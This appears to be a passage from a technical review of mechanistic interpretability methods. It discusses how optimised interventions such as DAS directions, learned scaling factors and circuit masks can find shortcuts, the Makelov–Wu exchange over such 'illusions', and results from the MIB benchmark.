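The edits are less restricted than "a single head" suggests. Only b_h is limited to one head, so the edit writes through that head but can read all 32 heads in the layer. It has 4,096 learned values in a and 128 in b_h, while a scaling factor is a single value. The result therefore doesn't show that scaling random heads would work equally well. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be connected to what the model treats as true, even if they have no special control over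 the text it generates.

### A direction that creates its own route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an optimised intervention can succeed through a component that plays no part in the behaviour. They studied patches along one learned direction v of length 1. If h is the original activation and h* comes from the partner input, the patched activation is:

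h' = h + [(h* − h) · v] v

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. The table shows patches from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

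| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction gets its information from the first unit and its effect from the second. It produces the right output even though the network never uses either unit to compute that output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to learn a direction that carries the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, then in the residual stream. Each MLP activation has 3,072 entries, but the output weights reduce it to 768, which discards at least 2,304 independent directions. Such directions can act like the first unit in the example. To test for this, the researchers removed the discarded part of each learned direction and patched along the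 rest.

| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the original answer, while replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed. The residual stream direction passed the same test. A patch along one direction is also roughly equivalent to an edit of the kind ROME makes, which could explain why edits succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

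In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will often include an ignored part. When they apply the test to the third unit of the example network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, removing the ignored part cuts the patch's effect to 20%.

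This calculation depends on the length of the vector that remains. Wu and colleagues leave it shortened and say restoring it to length 1 would make the loss larger. But restoring the length brings the effect back to 100% under the patching formula. The same is true of the misleading mixed direction, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The example can't show whether the test works, and the GPT-2 results are more informative.

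Their other objection is that patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task where GPT-2 scores 91.6%, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as the better measure, since several components contribute to the answer and three with this effect would change it. That defence is reasonable for a component that contributes a share of the signal, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer had the opposite effect, unless the layer contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but implausible as a general explanation.

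### How often an optimiser takes the shortcut

In 2026, Liu and Chen built models with planted hidden pathways, which allow a more direct test. They trained DAS on these models and measured the share of successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead. On the pronoun task, with pathways that push units out of range, the share was 81–100%. On verb agreement, it was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

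Applying a direction more strongly than in training can also make it rely on the pathways, and so mislead, even if it is sound at the training strength. When Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned on the unaltered Pythia models and applied them at up to four times the normal swap strength, 39–63% of the successes on pronouns relied on the pathways.

In GPT-2 small, a penalty for pushing later activations away from natural ones made DAS rely less on the pathways. The share of its successes on pronouns that depended on them fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when DAS could not use the directions that normally carry the signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the pathways.

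Experiments with planted pathways show what an optimiser does when a shortcut exists, but they don't measure how common shortcuts are. In the unaltered Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from its usual direction and from the main direction of variation. None of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, which suggests that the real signal extends over more directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement under the same restriction depended heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true mechanism there.

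### What limits a learned scale

Scaling factors are more constrained than learned directions. In the copying network, multiplying the hidden units (1, 0, 1) by any factors leaves the second unit at 0, so scaling cannot activate the dormant route. It can produce an output of 5 only by amplifying the signal in the third unit. This is the strongest argument for the restriction that Stoehr and colleagues impose. But the argument applies only to the activation that the researcher scales. Later components are still non-linear, and a large factor or an unusual combination of factors can push them into states they never normally reach.

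A single prompt also has many scaling factors, often hundreds, while the main target is just the difference between two logits at two settings of β, so many combinations of factors could reach it.

A sparsity penalty narrows this choice but does not necessarily make the result more faithful to the model. Suppose heads A and B add 2.2 and 2.0 to a logit difference, and the optimiser must lower the total by 2. The smallest sum of absolute changes to the scales comes from scaling A down by 91% and leaving B alone. The resulting map shows one important head in a model that relies almost equally on two. If B had contributed 2.4, the map would have shown only B. Because an L1 penalty favours the smallest total change to the scales that has the required effect, it may make a behaviour look more localised than it is.

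Testing on held-out prompts can detect settings that fit only a few sentences, but not a shortcut that works on every sentence of the same kind. Liu and Chen measured their pathway-driven successes on held-out prompts, and Wang and Veitch also kept 40% of their questions out of training.

Agreement with other methods is better evidence when those methods could have disagreed. For one prompt about conflicting capitals, Stoehr and colleagues found that learned scalars, activation patching, attribution patching and direct logit attribution all highlighted tokens such as the false capital, "London". Some of this overlap follows from their design, because all four methods depend on the same difference between two logits, and an optimiser's first steps follow much the same gradient that attribution patching uses. Activation patching is the most independent check because it swaps in real activations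 and involves no training.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks, models and partner inputs. One part covers circuits. A method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their activations on a partner input, and computes:

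faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" means a model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures departure from the full model in either direction, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 does well on the first score but is penalised by 0.3 on the second.

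They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they knew in advance. This let them score a method by how often it ranks a true connection above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table shows how far each method's circuit departs from the full model in two ordinary models (0 is best), then the method's score on the known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
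|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, partner's activation | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Slopes averaged along a path of inputs | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Slopes averaged along a path of activations | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
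| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The learned mask comes from the circuit search of Li and Janson, which adjusts all the connections together to preserve the model's predictions while keeping few connections. The mask scored 0.74 on the known circuit, far above chance and within the range of the gradient methods, so the optimiser found much of the real structure. But considering connections jointly gave no clear advantage, and the search did worse than most gradient methods on multiple choice. It also needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

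Searching with the partner's activation gives by far the best result on GPT-2 small, but the worst of the three on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the GPT-2 result, because the benchmark evaluates every circuit by substituting the partner's activations. A method that searches with the same substitution has an advantage that need not reflect the model's mechanism. The gap on the known circuit, 0.73 against 0.78, is weak evidence that the mean is better, because it comes from one small model and one task, but it does show that the large advantage on GPT-2 doesn't carry over. Mueller and colleagues also tested the optimal constants only partially, because they learned them before the circuit search, whereas Li and Janson recommend learning them together with a mask.

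Patching each connection separately is the method that attribution patching approximates, yet it does worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. DAS did best overall, but for most tasks the score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, which DAS learns to maximise. The planted pathways show that a method can score highly on this measure while finding the wrong mechanism.

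These are baseline results from 2025, and the benchmark's public leaderboards accept new entries. The circuit scores measure how well a method chooses which connections to keep, so they are more relevant to learned masks than to scaling factors that amplify or reverse a component's output.

### Checks that separate the two readings

Refitting from several random seeds shows whether the objective has one solution or many. Head gating and Edge Pruning both produced different components from different starting points, and the steering vectors that Stoehr and colleagues fitted five times pointed in a different direction each time. Scaling factors should be tested in the same way. Even if they are stable, the model may not rely on the highlighted components, because an optimiser can reach the same artificial solution every time. A researcher should therefore also vary the sparsity weight and the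 margin, since a component that stands out at only one setting of the objective is weak evidence about the model.

Fitting the same intervention at randomly chosen sites tests whether the selected sites are special. Both fits should use the same number of learned values, the same penalty and the same training effort, because the selected heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment lost most of their advantage once both sets of heads had optimised edits. For scaling factors, a researcher could train on random sets of locations and compare how large the factors must be to flip the answer. If random sets do as well with the same total penalty, the selected set's success is no evidence for localisation.

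Another test is to apply the intervention at strengths that were not used in training. Stoehr and colleagues train at β = 1 and β = −1. Suppose one intervention strengthens a contribution that the model already makes, and another activates a pathway that has no effect until β reaches two thirds. The table gives invented values for the effect of each on the logit difference.

| β | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
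|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing contribution | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Route that opens at a threshold | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The two are identical at the strength used in training and differ at every other strength. Gradients in the unaltered model also predict the effect of small strengths β. If each location has activation h and learned factor α, the slope of the logit difference at β = 0 is the sum of α(gradient · h) over all locations. Factors that strengthen existing contributions should produce a clear slope in the intended direction. A slope near zero followed by a large effect at β = 1 would suggest that the intervention has to activate something the model was not using, although a saturated component that the model does use can produce the same pattern. Scaling that component alone to zero would help distinguish these cases, because removing a component the model relies on should change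 the answer unless another component compensates.
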